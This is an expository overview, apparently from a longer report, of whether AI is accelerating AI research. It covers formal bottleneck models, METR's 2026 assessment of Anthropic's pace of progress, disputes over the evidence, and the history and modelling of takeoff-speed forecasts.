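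Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a general formula for this limit:

maximum research output = L × h^(−1/(1−σ))

Here L is the output of the human researchers on their own, h is the share of tasks that only people can do, and σ describes how well extra work on one task can make up for less work on another. With a σ of 0 and an h of 10%, the maximum is ten times L, as in the example. With the same h and Tadepalli's central value for σ, 0.61, it is about 370 times L. Nobody knows the right value of σ for AI research, so the limit is very uncertain.

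The limit also rises as AI learns to do more of the tasks. Reducing the human share from 10% to 5% doubles the limit if σ is 0 and raises it about sixfold if σ is 0.61. The loop therefore depends on whether AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

Tadepalli estimates this speed from METR's time horizons, assuming that an AI system can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Each doubling of the time horizon then automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do. In 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities, both conditions for a software intelligence explosion held 49% of the time. Human tasks were the only obstacle in 7% of the simulations, and in 37% the only obstacle was that AI researchers became efficient too slowly. Both obstacles occurred in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading these shares as probabilities,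 and the model leaves out limits from experiment compute.

The assumption about task length is doubtful for the work that may matter most. A research director might choose a new direction in an hour, and a model that completes week-long programming jobs might still choose badly. If 2% of research work always required humans and σ were 0, output could never exceed 50 times the human level.

People still make these choices. According to OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each human workday in August 2026, while people set the priorities and judged the results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's agents seldom did high-level planning.

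But "judgement" covers several skills, and models are worse at some than at others. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, the best model beat the experts at choosing experiments for a given problem. Models were worse at deciding whether a result was more than noise. The strongest experts began by measuring how much identical runs differed and later ignored any improvement smaller than that difference, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. The test did not cover choosing which problem to work on.

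If human judgement were slowing the loop, agents' finished work would pile up waiting for someone to decide what to do with it. Running more agents would lengthen the queue without increasing the number of improvements that reach the next model.

Training runs also slow the loop because they can take three months or more, which sets a minimum time between model generations. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could avoid some of the wait by repeatedly post-training the same model, but nobody knows how much this can improve it.

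### Growth spurts that stall

AI will probably help with some parts of model training more than others. Cunningham and colleagues show that this can produce a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows down. Suppose training consists of two necessary parts, and the total compute cost is the sum of their costs. Efficiency is the inverse of cost, so

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A is overall efficiency and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two parts. Both parts start at 2, which makes A equal to 1. AI can improve only A₂.

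Suppose that A₂ doubles once a year at first, and that AI researchers' speed at improving it rises with the square of A. Suppose also that human labour and chips stay constant, and that improvements to A₂ never get harder to find.

| A₂ | A | Second part's share of the cost | Doublings of A₂ per year | Doublings of A per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% | 1.8 | 0.59 |
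| 8 | 1.6 | 20% | 2.6 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.78 | 11% | 3.2 | 0.35 |
| 32 | 1.88 | 6% | 3.5 | 0.21 |

Overall progress speeds up at first, then slows to less than half its original pace, even though AI is improving its own part faster than ever. Once that part takes little effort, reducing it further hardly matters, and A can never exceed 2. The first two rows show a self-sustaining acceleration, but extrapolating from them would wrongly predict that it lasts.

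The spurt ends even sooner if the part that AI improves has little room for improvement. A kernel that already runs at half its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. If it accounts for half the cost of training, bringing it to maximum speed moves the company from the first row of the table to the second, and the gains stop there.

Progress could resume if AI learned to improve the other part, or if someone found a method that didn't need it. Not every algorithm has a low ceiling, and some have improved by orders of magnitude. But Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making finished models run faster, and less with new architectures. This could weaken the loop, because the switch to Transformers probably saved more compute than any other single change. A company could detect that a spurt was stalling by recording how much compute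 each part of training uses. The parts that AI improves would make up a shrinking share of the total, and overall efficiency would grow more slowly.

### Faster progress on checkable tasks only

A loop might keep accelerating without making AI much better at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help find better algorithms from the broad ones that affect the wider economy. Only the narrow capabilities have to improve for the loop to continue.

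AI could improve at different rates in different fields because of the data available in each. Automatic checks give quick feedback on code and mathematics, but Chan and colleagues expect that progress in fields such as biology may have to rely on real-world feedback, which is slower, noisier and more expensive.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much models depend on a clear score by hiding the scoring method in four of their tasks. Relative to the experts, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. The comparison is unfair to the models because the experts had known the scoring method, and with only four tasks neither fall is statistically significant. Both models lost a similar proportion of their efficiency, so the test gives no sign that newer models depend more on a clear score.

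Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* describes current AI progress as broad, because AI is getting better at many tasks instead of becoming superhuman at a few. If this continues, a large gap between narrow and broad capabilities is less likely. Narrow progress could also lead to broader improvements. For example, Cunningham and colleagues imagine a system that, while trying to raise a benchmark score, finds a way for models to learn from very few examples during use.

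A lack of broad ability could also slow the loop. If the next major learning algorithm requires research vision that no benchmark rewards, agents that are good only at checkable tasks will run out of improvements they can find. The warning sign would be that gains accelerate on research tasks with a known score but not on the same kinds of task with a hidden score.

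## Evidence of acceleration inside AI companies

Outsiders can see how quickly new models improve, but only the companies know how much computation, data, human work and AI help went into each one. Anthropic has published some of its own figures. In 2026 it also opened internal records to METR, which tests AI agents. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5.

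### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic ran for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a longer list from METR that also includes metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, as well as forecasts for a future model.

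METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse the data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could turn down individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

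Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
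| AECI, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how difficulty varies among tasks. Changing that assumption gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR offers two readings of the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

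Unreleased models also affect the result. METR put public and private models on one timeline by dating each from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at the old pace. Including the unreleased models makes a lasting change in pace more plausible and raises the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

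METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, and that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, an 80% share means that AI adds about 0.8 times the old rate, and that progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate. If the pace is only 1.4 times the old one, AI adds about a third of the old rate.

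For now, the acceleration comes mostly from AI helping people. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to Bot Mutiny, AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although staff described "signs of life".

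Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check this finding or the 80% figure. The figures that would show how much of the acceleration came from algorithms are also missing.

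### What a doubled pace would require

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out that if capability rises twice as fast while training compute grows at its old rate, the pace of software progress must have more than doubled, perhaps to 2.5 to 3 times what it was.

Suppose that better software used to cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold a year while training compute grew fivefold, so that effective compute grew 50-fold. If capability follows the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the pace of capability gains requires effective compute to grow 2,500-fold (50 × 50) a year. With training compute still growing fivefold, software would have to contribute the remaining factor of 500, which is 2.7 times its old pace on a logarithmic scale. If software had contributed only threefold a year before, it would now have to contribute 45-fold.

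A 500-fold saving in one year is far above the usual estimates, even for companies that are catching up with a leader. Anthropic's software may have improved that quickly, but it is at least as likely that a point on the index no longer corresponds to the same multiple of compute. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no scale of AI capability has equal units. Unlike with degrees Celsius, nobody knows whether the step from 150 to 160 on a capability index is as large as the step from 130 to 140. If it isn't, an index score that rises twice as fast may not mean that the models are improving twice as fast.

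### Anthropic's own figures

In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) summarises the filing. The share of code Claude writes is weak evidence of a self-improvement loop, because a person who specifies each function and checks the result may still have done most of the thinking.

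Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. The index began to rise faster around October 2025, several months before Claude led even 1% of the work, so AI could have sped up the earlier work only as an assistant.

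Writing more code does not necessarily produce proportionally more research. Anthropic's account of its work, which 53AI reproduces, separates engineering (writing code, building infrastructure and supervising training) from research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next). In July, Kwa (2026) used a similar division to interpret an earlier finding that Anthropic's contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The conclusions are Kwa's own, and others at METR disagree with them.

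The simplest version of the model is

research output = (code)^½ × (other work)^½

The exponents reflect an assumption that researchers spent half their time on code before AI. If their other work stays the same, eight times the code multiplies a researcher's output by √8, or about 2.8. This estimate barely changes if code substitutes for other work somewhat more or less easily. But if code couldn't substitute for other work at all, researchers would have no reason to write eight times as much. Spending the time saved on coding on their other work could at most double that work, so they would have no use for more than twice the code.

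The whole company speeds up less than its researchers, because experiments also need compute. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb that the pace of progress is proportional to researchers' speed raised to the power of 0.55. The next table applies both formulas to the original figure and to two less generous assumptions about the code.

| Assumption about the code | Increase in useful code | Increase in output per researcher | Increase in the pace of progress |
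|---|---|---|---|
| Each line is as useful as before | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| AI needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same function | 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| AI needs 1.5 times as many lines, and half the code is barely useful | 2.7 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

The 1.83 figure comes from a METR trial in early 2025, in which developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines of code when they could use AI. Models have changed a lot since then. The last row follows an objection from one of Kwa's colleagues. Kwa still thinks coding agents have probably more than doubled researchers' output, not counting any help with work other than code. But the argument assumes that people divide their time sensibly, and they may write more code simply because it has become easy or fun.

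The same formulas, applied to the newer figure of 45, give a 6.7-fold increase in a researcher's output and a 2.8-fold increase in the pace of progress, well above METR's estimate. The formulas are less reliable for such a large increase, and the filing uses a different baseline from the earlier figure. Still, the gap suggests that much of the additional code is less useful for research than the old code was.

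Self-reports have a similar problem. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff's average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A survey by METR (2026) distinguishes speed from value, because people also use AI for tasks that it does quickly but that would not be worth doing without it. In May, a review by METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's earlier staff survey provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

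Cotra takes the polls more seriously because they roughly match a calculation that works backwards from the pace of software progress to the speed of researchers. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, making software progress two to three times as fast requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast. Because ideas get harder to find, sustaining that pace might by now require them to work ten times as fast. Kwa's estimate for the spring was only a factor of two to three. Both figures could be right if AI became far more helpful over the summer. Otherwise, much of the doubling must have come from something other than faster researchers.

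### The threshold for AI-accelerated progress

These uncertainties matter for Anthropic's safety policy, which contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that the company meets this threshold if it observes *or expects* progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

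In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. The private version was less certain, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

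At the beginning of November, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On November 10, it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on the overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current models. The announcement was therefore a forecast that AI would at least double the pace of progress. Four days earlier, after reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought the company had probably already crossed the threshold.

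### Algorithms, data or tuning to tests

This evidence doesn't establish what AI and human researchers improved. On December 4, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, while compute remained "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These claims are compatible because researchers need compute to discover and test algorithms, but the claim about algorithmic progress doesn't distinguish new learning algorithms from better data.

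Kaplan's figures indicate that some of the gains arose after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, lists models' pretraining losses and AECI scores. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, about 0.876, but scored 137, which is below o1.

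Post-training clearly made a large difference, but at least four changes could have produced it:

- **New algorithms.** Researchers may have found a better way to learn from successes and failures.
- **More or better data.** Developers may have supplied more exercises and training environments for the same algorithm.
- **More computation after pretraining.** A longer run of reinforcement learning can raise scores without a new method, even if total training compute grows no faster than before.
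- **Tuning to benchmarks.** Developers may have trained the models on tasks that resemble the tests.

AI could have helped with any of them, so even if it caused 80% of the acceleration, we could not infer from that what share was algorithmic.

### Did Anthropic catch up or speed up?

A November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist began in 2024, offers the rival explanation that Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. The pace of improvement in Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's earlier speedup, since agents were too weak at the time.

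Further evidence makes it plausible that other companies sped up before Anthropic did. The best score on Epoch AI's general index also began to rise faster in spring 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves by how well they predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed this to reasoning models. If other companies had already sped up, using Anthropic's slower period before October 2025 as the baseline makes a large increase easier to find.

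METR partly agrees with the critics, since it thinks other factors influenced the acceleration in late 2025. They disagree about why progress has stayed fast. A new training method could sustain a higher pace for a long time, as nostalgebraist argues it did at OpenAI, so a year of rapid progress doesn't by itself prove that AI is the cause. METR's reasons for thinking AI is the cause are among the redacted parts. Its judgement deserves weight because it saw evidence that the critics haven't seen, but without that evidence outsiders can't tell how well METR can answer this objection.

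METR's graph can also be read one model family at a time. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) refits the data with a sudden jump when Anthropic moved from its Opus models to Mythos. The slope after the jump was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times with a ten-week delay for researchers to put the new model to use. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Opus 4.7 gives some support for the jump. That model came out after Mythos Preview but scored only about one point above the old trend, while Mythos Preview scored almost six points above it.

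These fits are exploratory, and each relies on few models with wide margins of error. dprkay tentatively concludes that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and only recently became twice as fast. dprkay also lists hiring and the rising share of compute spent on reinforcement learning as partial explanations. That share couldn't keep rising this way much longer, because it is already high and has little room to double again.

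Which explanation is right matters for the feedback loop, but even the sceptical one, that AI did not cause the acceleration, is some evidence for a stronger loop. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three links: more capable AI adds research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. If AI caused the acceleration, the first link is stronger than Davidson had thought. If it did not, the same effort must now produce more progress, which makes the last link stronger.

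The middle link is harder to judge. A doubling of the pace without faster growth in training compute is evidence against the view that scarce compute prevents any large gain from research labour. Davidson thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later, particularly if new algorithms work only in larger training runs. Anthropic's computing resources were also growing throughout, so the data don't show what would happen if the number of chips were fixed.

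### Data that would settle the question

Anthropic proposes that companies regularly publish measurements of how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how compute is allocated. It also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside Anthropic with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. The measurements would show the growth of automation, but a rising share of AI-led work does not show whether progress comes from better algorithms or better data.

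Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have each published their company's pretraining loss over time. Pachocki suggested limits, based partly on loss, that companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that companies could shift their loss figures by changing their training or the format of the test. According to oaoage, he also fears that a limit on loss would push development towards reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't capture and which could be more dangerous.

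Each company calculates loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their values. If outsiders also knew the compute spent on each model, they could see how quickly pretraining efficiency had risen, which is why Cunningham and colleagues have asked for the real compute figures.

| Possible cause of faster progress | Measurement that would reveal it |
|---|---|
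| Better learning algorithms | Train with last year's and this year's algorithms on the same data, at several sizes |
| Better data and environments | Train with one algorithm on last year's and this year's data, using the same compute |
| More post-training | Publish the operations spent on pretraining and on reinforcement learning for each model |
| Tuning to benchmarks | Test old and new models on fresh private tasks, including tasks without a simple score |
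| More people or more experiments | Publish research headcount and experiment compute for each quarter |
| Help from AI | Give randomly chosen projects more or less AI assistance, and record who proposed each improvement that reached the next model |

Retraining the largest models for such comparisons would be expensive, but companies could use smaller ones and check whether the differences grow or shrink with size. Keeping records of spending and of where improvements came from would cost much less. Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle, since the results would tell competitors which methods work. Evaluators could see the details and publish only the share of progress due to each cause, but a company may redact even its estimates of algorithmic progress, as METR found. A company may also reduce evaluators' access during an assessment. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a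 planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

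## How algorithmic progress affects takeoff speed

METR found that Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as before, which is a much smaller change than most people mean by a fast takeoff. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. The research group AI Impacts quotes these definitions and adds that the criteria for whether a takeoff has happened are usually vague.

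### The original positions

The debate goes back to an exchange between Yudkowsky and Hanson in 2008. Yudkowsky thought an AI could go "FOOM". According to a passage from the debate quoted in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, this means the AI would become far smarter than anything else around within weeks or hours, and could soon deliver advances that would take people decades. Hanson expected gradual change. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that he thought the first such AIs would be uploaded human brains, which looks less likely now that machine learning has advanced so much faster than brain uploading. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took over as the main defender of the gradual view with a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*.

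Christiano's slow takeoff is still very fast by ordinary standards. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year, whereas at 3% annual growth a doubling takes about 23 years. He disagrees with Yudkowsky mostly about the time before very powerful AI exists, because he expects weaker systems to have transformed the world by then.

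A comment in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a world where AI can fully replace human workers, and total output is human output plus AI output. A takeoff counts as slow if total output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling comes when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output. In the four years before that, AI grew from almost nothing to the level of human output, which roughly doubled the total. With some human growth added, the takeoff is just slow enough to pass. If AI output instead grew tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as people, so there would be no earlier four-year doubling and the takeoff would be fast. The commenter raised their estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%.

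The weakness of this test is that AI could surpass every human researcher inside one company before world output changed much. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* includes this among its objections to using economic growth as a proxy. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy instead measures takeoff by AI's abilities. It estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, his estimate was about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

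More recent forecasts often measure takeoff speed by how many years of progress at the recent pace would fit into one calendar year. This measure is better for studying algorithmic progress because it doesn't depend on how quickly the rest of the economy adopts AI.

### Why the algorithmic route is the fastest

A company that wants twice as many chips has to wait for factories to make them and for a data centre with enough power to run them. Even with the world's stock of AI chips recently growing 3.3-fold a year, doubling it takes seven months. But if an AI agent finds a way to run models with half the computation, the company can copy the new program to all its machines and run twice as many AI researchers the same day.

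Ord gives examples of how long one round of self-improvement might take, depending on what is being improved. Designing a successor to EUV lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on chips, could take decades. Better pretraining takes months, and an agent can redesign its scaffold in seconds, although he expects scaffold improvements to run out quickly.

Better data are just as easy to copy as better algorithms, but they may take longer to produce if experts have to write them or if they come from physical experiments. A new learning algorithm can produce a better model only after a complete training run, so the speed of improvement through algorithms depends heavily on how long training takes.

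### Growth that outpaces every exponential

In the usual economic model, efficiency A grows as a power of itself:

dA/dt = k × A^r

Here k is a constant and r is the whole exponent. If r is above 1, A grows faster than any exponential and reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord shows that the second result does not follow from the first. His counterexample is

dA/dt = A × log A

Dividing both sides by A shows why this never reaches infinity. The growth rate is log A, which rises by the same amount with each doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, the next three take roughly half a year, a third of a year and a quarter of a year. These times keep shrinking, but their sum grows without bound, so infinitely many doublings would take forever. In a power law with an exponent of 2, by contrast, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into two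 years.

The next table compares the two with an ordinary exponential. All three start at the same level and growth rate, and the figures show the factor by which A has grown.

| Years | Exponential | A × log A | Power law with exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 5.6 | infinite |
| 2 | 7.4 | 595 | – |
| 3 | 20 | 190 million | – |

After six months, the last two columns differ by about 5%, which no existing measure of AI capability could detect. Ord therefore concludes that measuring the return over a limited period can't show whether growth is heading for infinity, unless one already knows the formula. Even if growth is not heading for infinity, the table's 190-million-fold gain in three years would be an explosion by any ordinary standard.

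The formula A × log A could apply if A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as their number grows, because they learn from one another. Ord regards this as a narrow possibility. Even a little duplicated work, or ideas getting slightly harder to find, would slow growth below this rate.

An infinite value can also mean less than it seems to. An AI system that becomes perfectly reliable at a task has an infinite average time between failures, but its success rate has only reached 100%. Similarly, an infinite time horizon on METR's measure would mean that a system never fails at the kinds of task in the test, though it might still be poor at other kinds.

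### Fixed and shrinking training times

The equations above treat improvement as continuous, but a new model can help with research only once it exists. Ord compares this to a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The feedback gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross that distance. The corresponding delay in AI development is the generation time, which can last months.

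When Ord takes these steps into account, growth reaches infinity only if generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period, and the gains add up without limit. The gains can even get smaller each round, as long as they do so slowly enough. But enormous gains can't make up for generation times that stay fixed.

The table illustrates the difference with invented figures. In each row, the first generation takes six months, and the last four columns show the factor by which efficiency has increased.

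| Generation time | Gain per generation | 12 months | 24 months | 30 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 6 months | 2-fold | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Always 6 months | 2-fold, then 4-fold, 8-fold and so on | 8 | 1,024 | 32,768 | 2.1 million |
| 20% shorter each time | 2-fold | 4 | 128 | infinite | – |
| 20% shorter each time, but at least 2 months | 2-fold | 4 | 64 | 512 | 4,096 |

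After two years, the second row is well ahead of the third, but only the third reaches infinity, because its generation times add up to exactly 30 months. No company could keep to that schedule until the end. A week before the 30-month mark, the next model would have to be ready in less than a day and a half, and soon afterwards each model would have to be ready in seconds.

In the last row, which is more realistic, progress accelerates while training gets shorter, then settles into a steady eightfold gain every six months. Ord finds a similar course quite plausible for AI. Progress would be exponential at human speed, accelerate for a period, become exponential again at a much faster machine speed, and level off as it approached some limit.

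Better learning algorithms can both shorten the generation time and increase the gain, but using more of the saving in training compute for one leaves less for the other.

Ord warns that AI progress could be unsafe even if it stays finite. If AI made research ten times as fast and the curve of progress otherwise kept its shape, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

### Three years of progress in one

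Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden made the most detailed public forecast of this kind, for Forethought in August 2025. It starts when AI can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast. From then on, the number of chips stays fixed, and the company never pauses to let people understand the new systems or check that they are safe.

Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 60% chance that software alone would then compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These are years of overall progress at the recent pace, from chips and software together. Davidson and Houlden assume each contributed half, so software has to make six years' worth of its own progress to match three years of overall progress. For scale, GPT-2 came out about three years before ChatGPT,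 and by their reckoning ChatGPT came out about three years before the reasoning model o3.

The forecast comes from many simulations that draw values from these ranges:

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Return to research at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Elasticity of progress with respect to AI labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
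| Progress left before software reaches its limits | 6 years | 11 years | 16 years |

Forethought based its estimate of the initial speed-up partly on a survey of five AI researchers. Their answers about overall progress imply that software progress would become about 10 times as fast, while combining their estimates for separate sources of speed-up gives 28 times. A simple economic model gives 15 times. Forethought deliberately chose a lower central estimate of 8 times.

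The distance to the limits is much more speculative. Forethought puts the computation in a human lifetime of learning at about 10²⁴ operations, and assumes that the first AI to automate research will take 10²⁸ operations to train. Matching the brain would then make training 10,000 times more efficient. Algorithms should also be able to do better than the brain, which seems to learn from very little data for its size and spends much of its time on things unrelated to AI research. Forethought guesses that this allows a further 10,000-fold to 10-billion-fold gain. It counts each tenfold gain as a year of progress because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. The simulations lower the return with every doubling until it reaches zero at the limit.

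The forecast for three years of progress in one year is much less sensitive to the model's details than the forecast for ten years in one. In a variant where AI takes over the research gradually, with correspondingly higher starting values, the first probability hardly changes, at 59%, but the second rises to 32%. The model doesn't distinguish new algorithms from synthetic data, so its forecasts don't depend on which of them drives progress.

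METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) used the same threshold in a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Participants estimated how likely progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. At that pace, each year would bring as much improvement as the period from just before ChatGPT to GPT-5.

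### Lower forecasts

In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI made two corrections to earlier estimates, with opposite effects. If software progress has been faster than those estimates assumed, the return to research would be higher, perhaps several-fold. But if much of that progress depended on larger training runs, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could not reproduce it. On balance, Ho now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than before. Ho gives about a 15% chance that software becomes 100,000 times more efficient in one year, which is five years of progress by Forethought's conversion. This is more sceptical than Davidson and Houlden's view, but it doesn't rule out an extremely fast takeoff.

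Lambert rules out a fast takeoff more firmly, at least for the next few years. He expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight, because adding agents and compute also adds repetition and waste. He argues that AI is taking over engineering and then model tuning, but that the next step would require new paradigms, which he sees no simple way to reach by scaling up. He adds that people will continue to decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of research compute.

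His point about new paradigms fits the tests in which agents improved familiar methods but could not reinvent an unfamiliar one. The prediction of linear progress is harder to assess, because whether progress looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it. As Ord notes, chess programs improve roughly linearly in Elo points but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Linear progress on a capability index could likewise coincide with an exponential fall in the cost of a given ability.

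In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This is a bigger shortfall than in any of the four cases calculated from Cunningham and colleagues' figures, where the loop ranged from slightly above the threshold to about a quarter of the required strength. Naam also argued in September that AI progress showed no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's findings at Anthropic, published in November, weaken that argument, although a doubling of the pace does not amount to runaway acceleration.

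*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) also compares forecasts that extrapolate METR's time horizons with the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time in real work at OpenAI and Google. An extrapolation based on the Epoch Capabilities Index gives 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1. That is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, which matters because a low starting point doesn't by itself prevent a fast takeoff. Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic, the company where METR found the acceleration.

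Forecasts have also changed a lot without much new evidence. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) updated the forecasts behind AI 2027, a scenario with a very fast takeoff, and moved the median date for the full automation of coding by about three to five years. Most of the change came from a better model of how AI automates research.

### Three scenarios on the same assumptions

The rough calculation below, which is not Forethought's own, uses Forethought's middle values to illustrate how much these disagreements matter for takeoff speed. In this scenario, AI has just taken over all the research, software progress is eight times as fast as before, and the elasticity with respect to AI labour is 0.3. The number of chips doubles once a year, about half the recent rate on a logarithmic scale.

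Forethought counts any improvement as a doubling of software if it is as useful as having twice as many AI researchers. Such a doubling has recently taken about three months, so at eight times the pace the first one takes 11 days. The time for each later doubling is

previous time × 2^(0.3 × (1/return − 1))

At the recent pace, a year of overall progress equals eight doublings, four from software and four from chips. Chip growth has since slowed to only two doublings a year.

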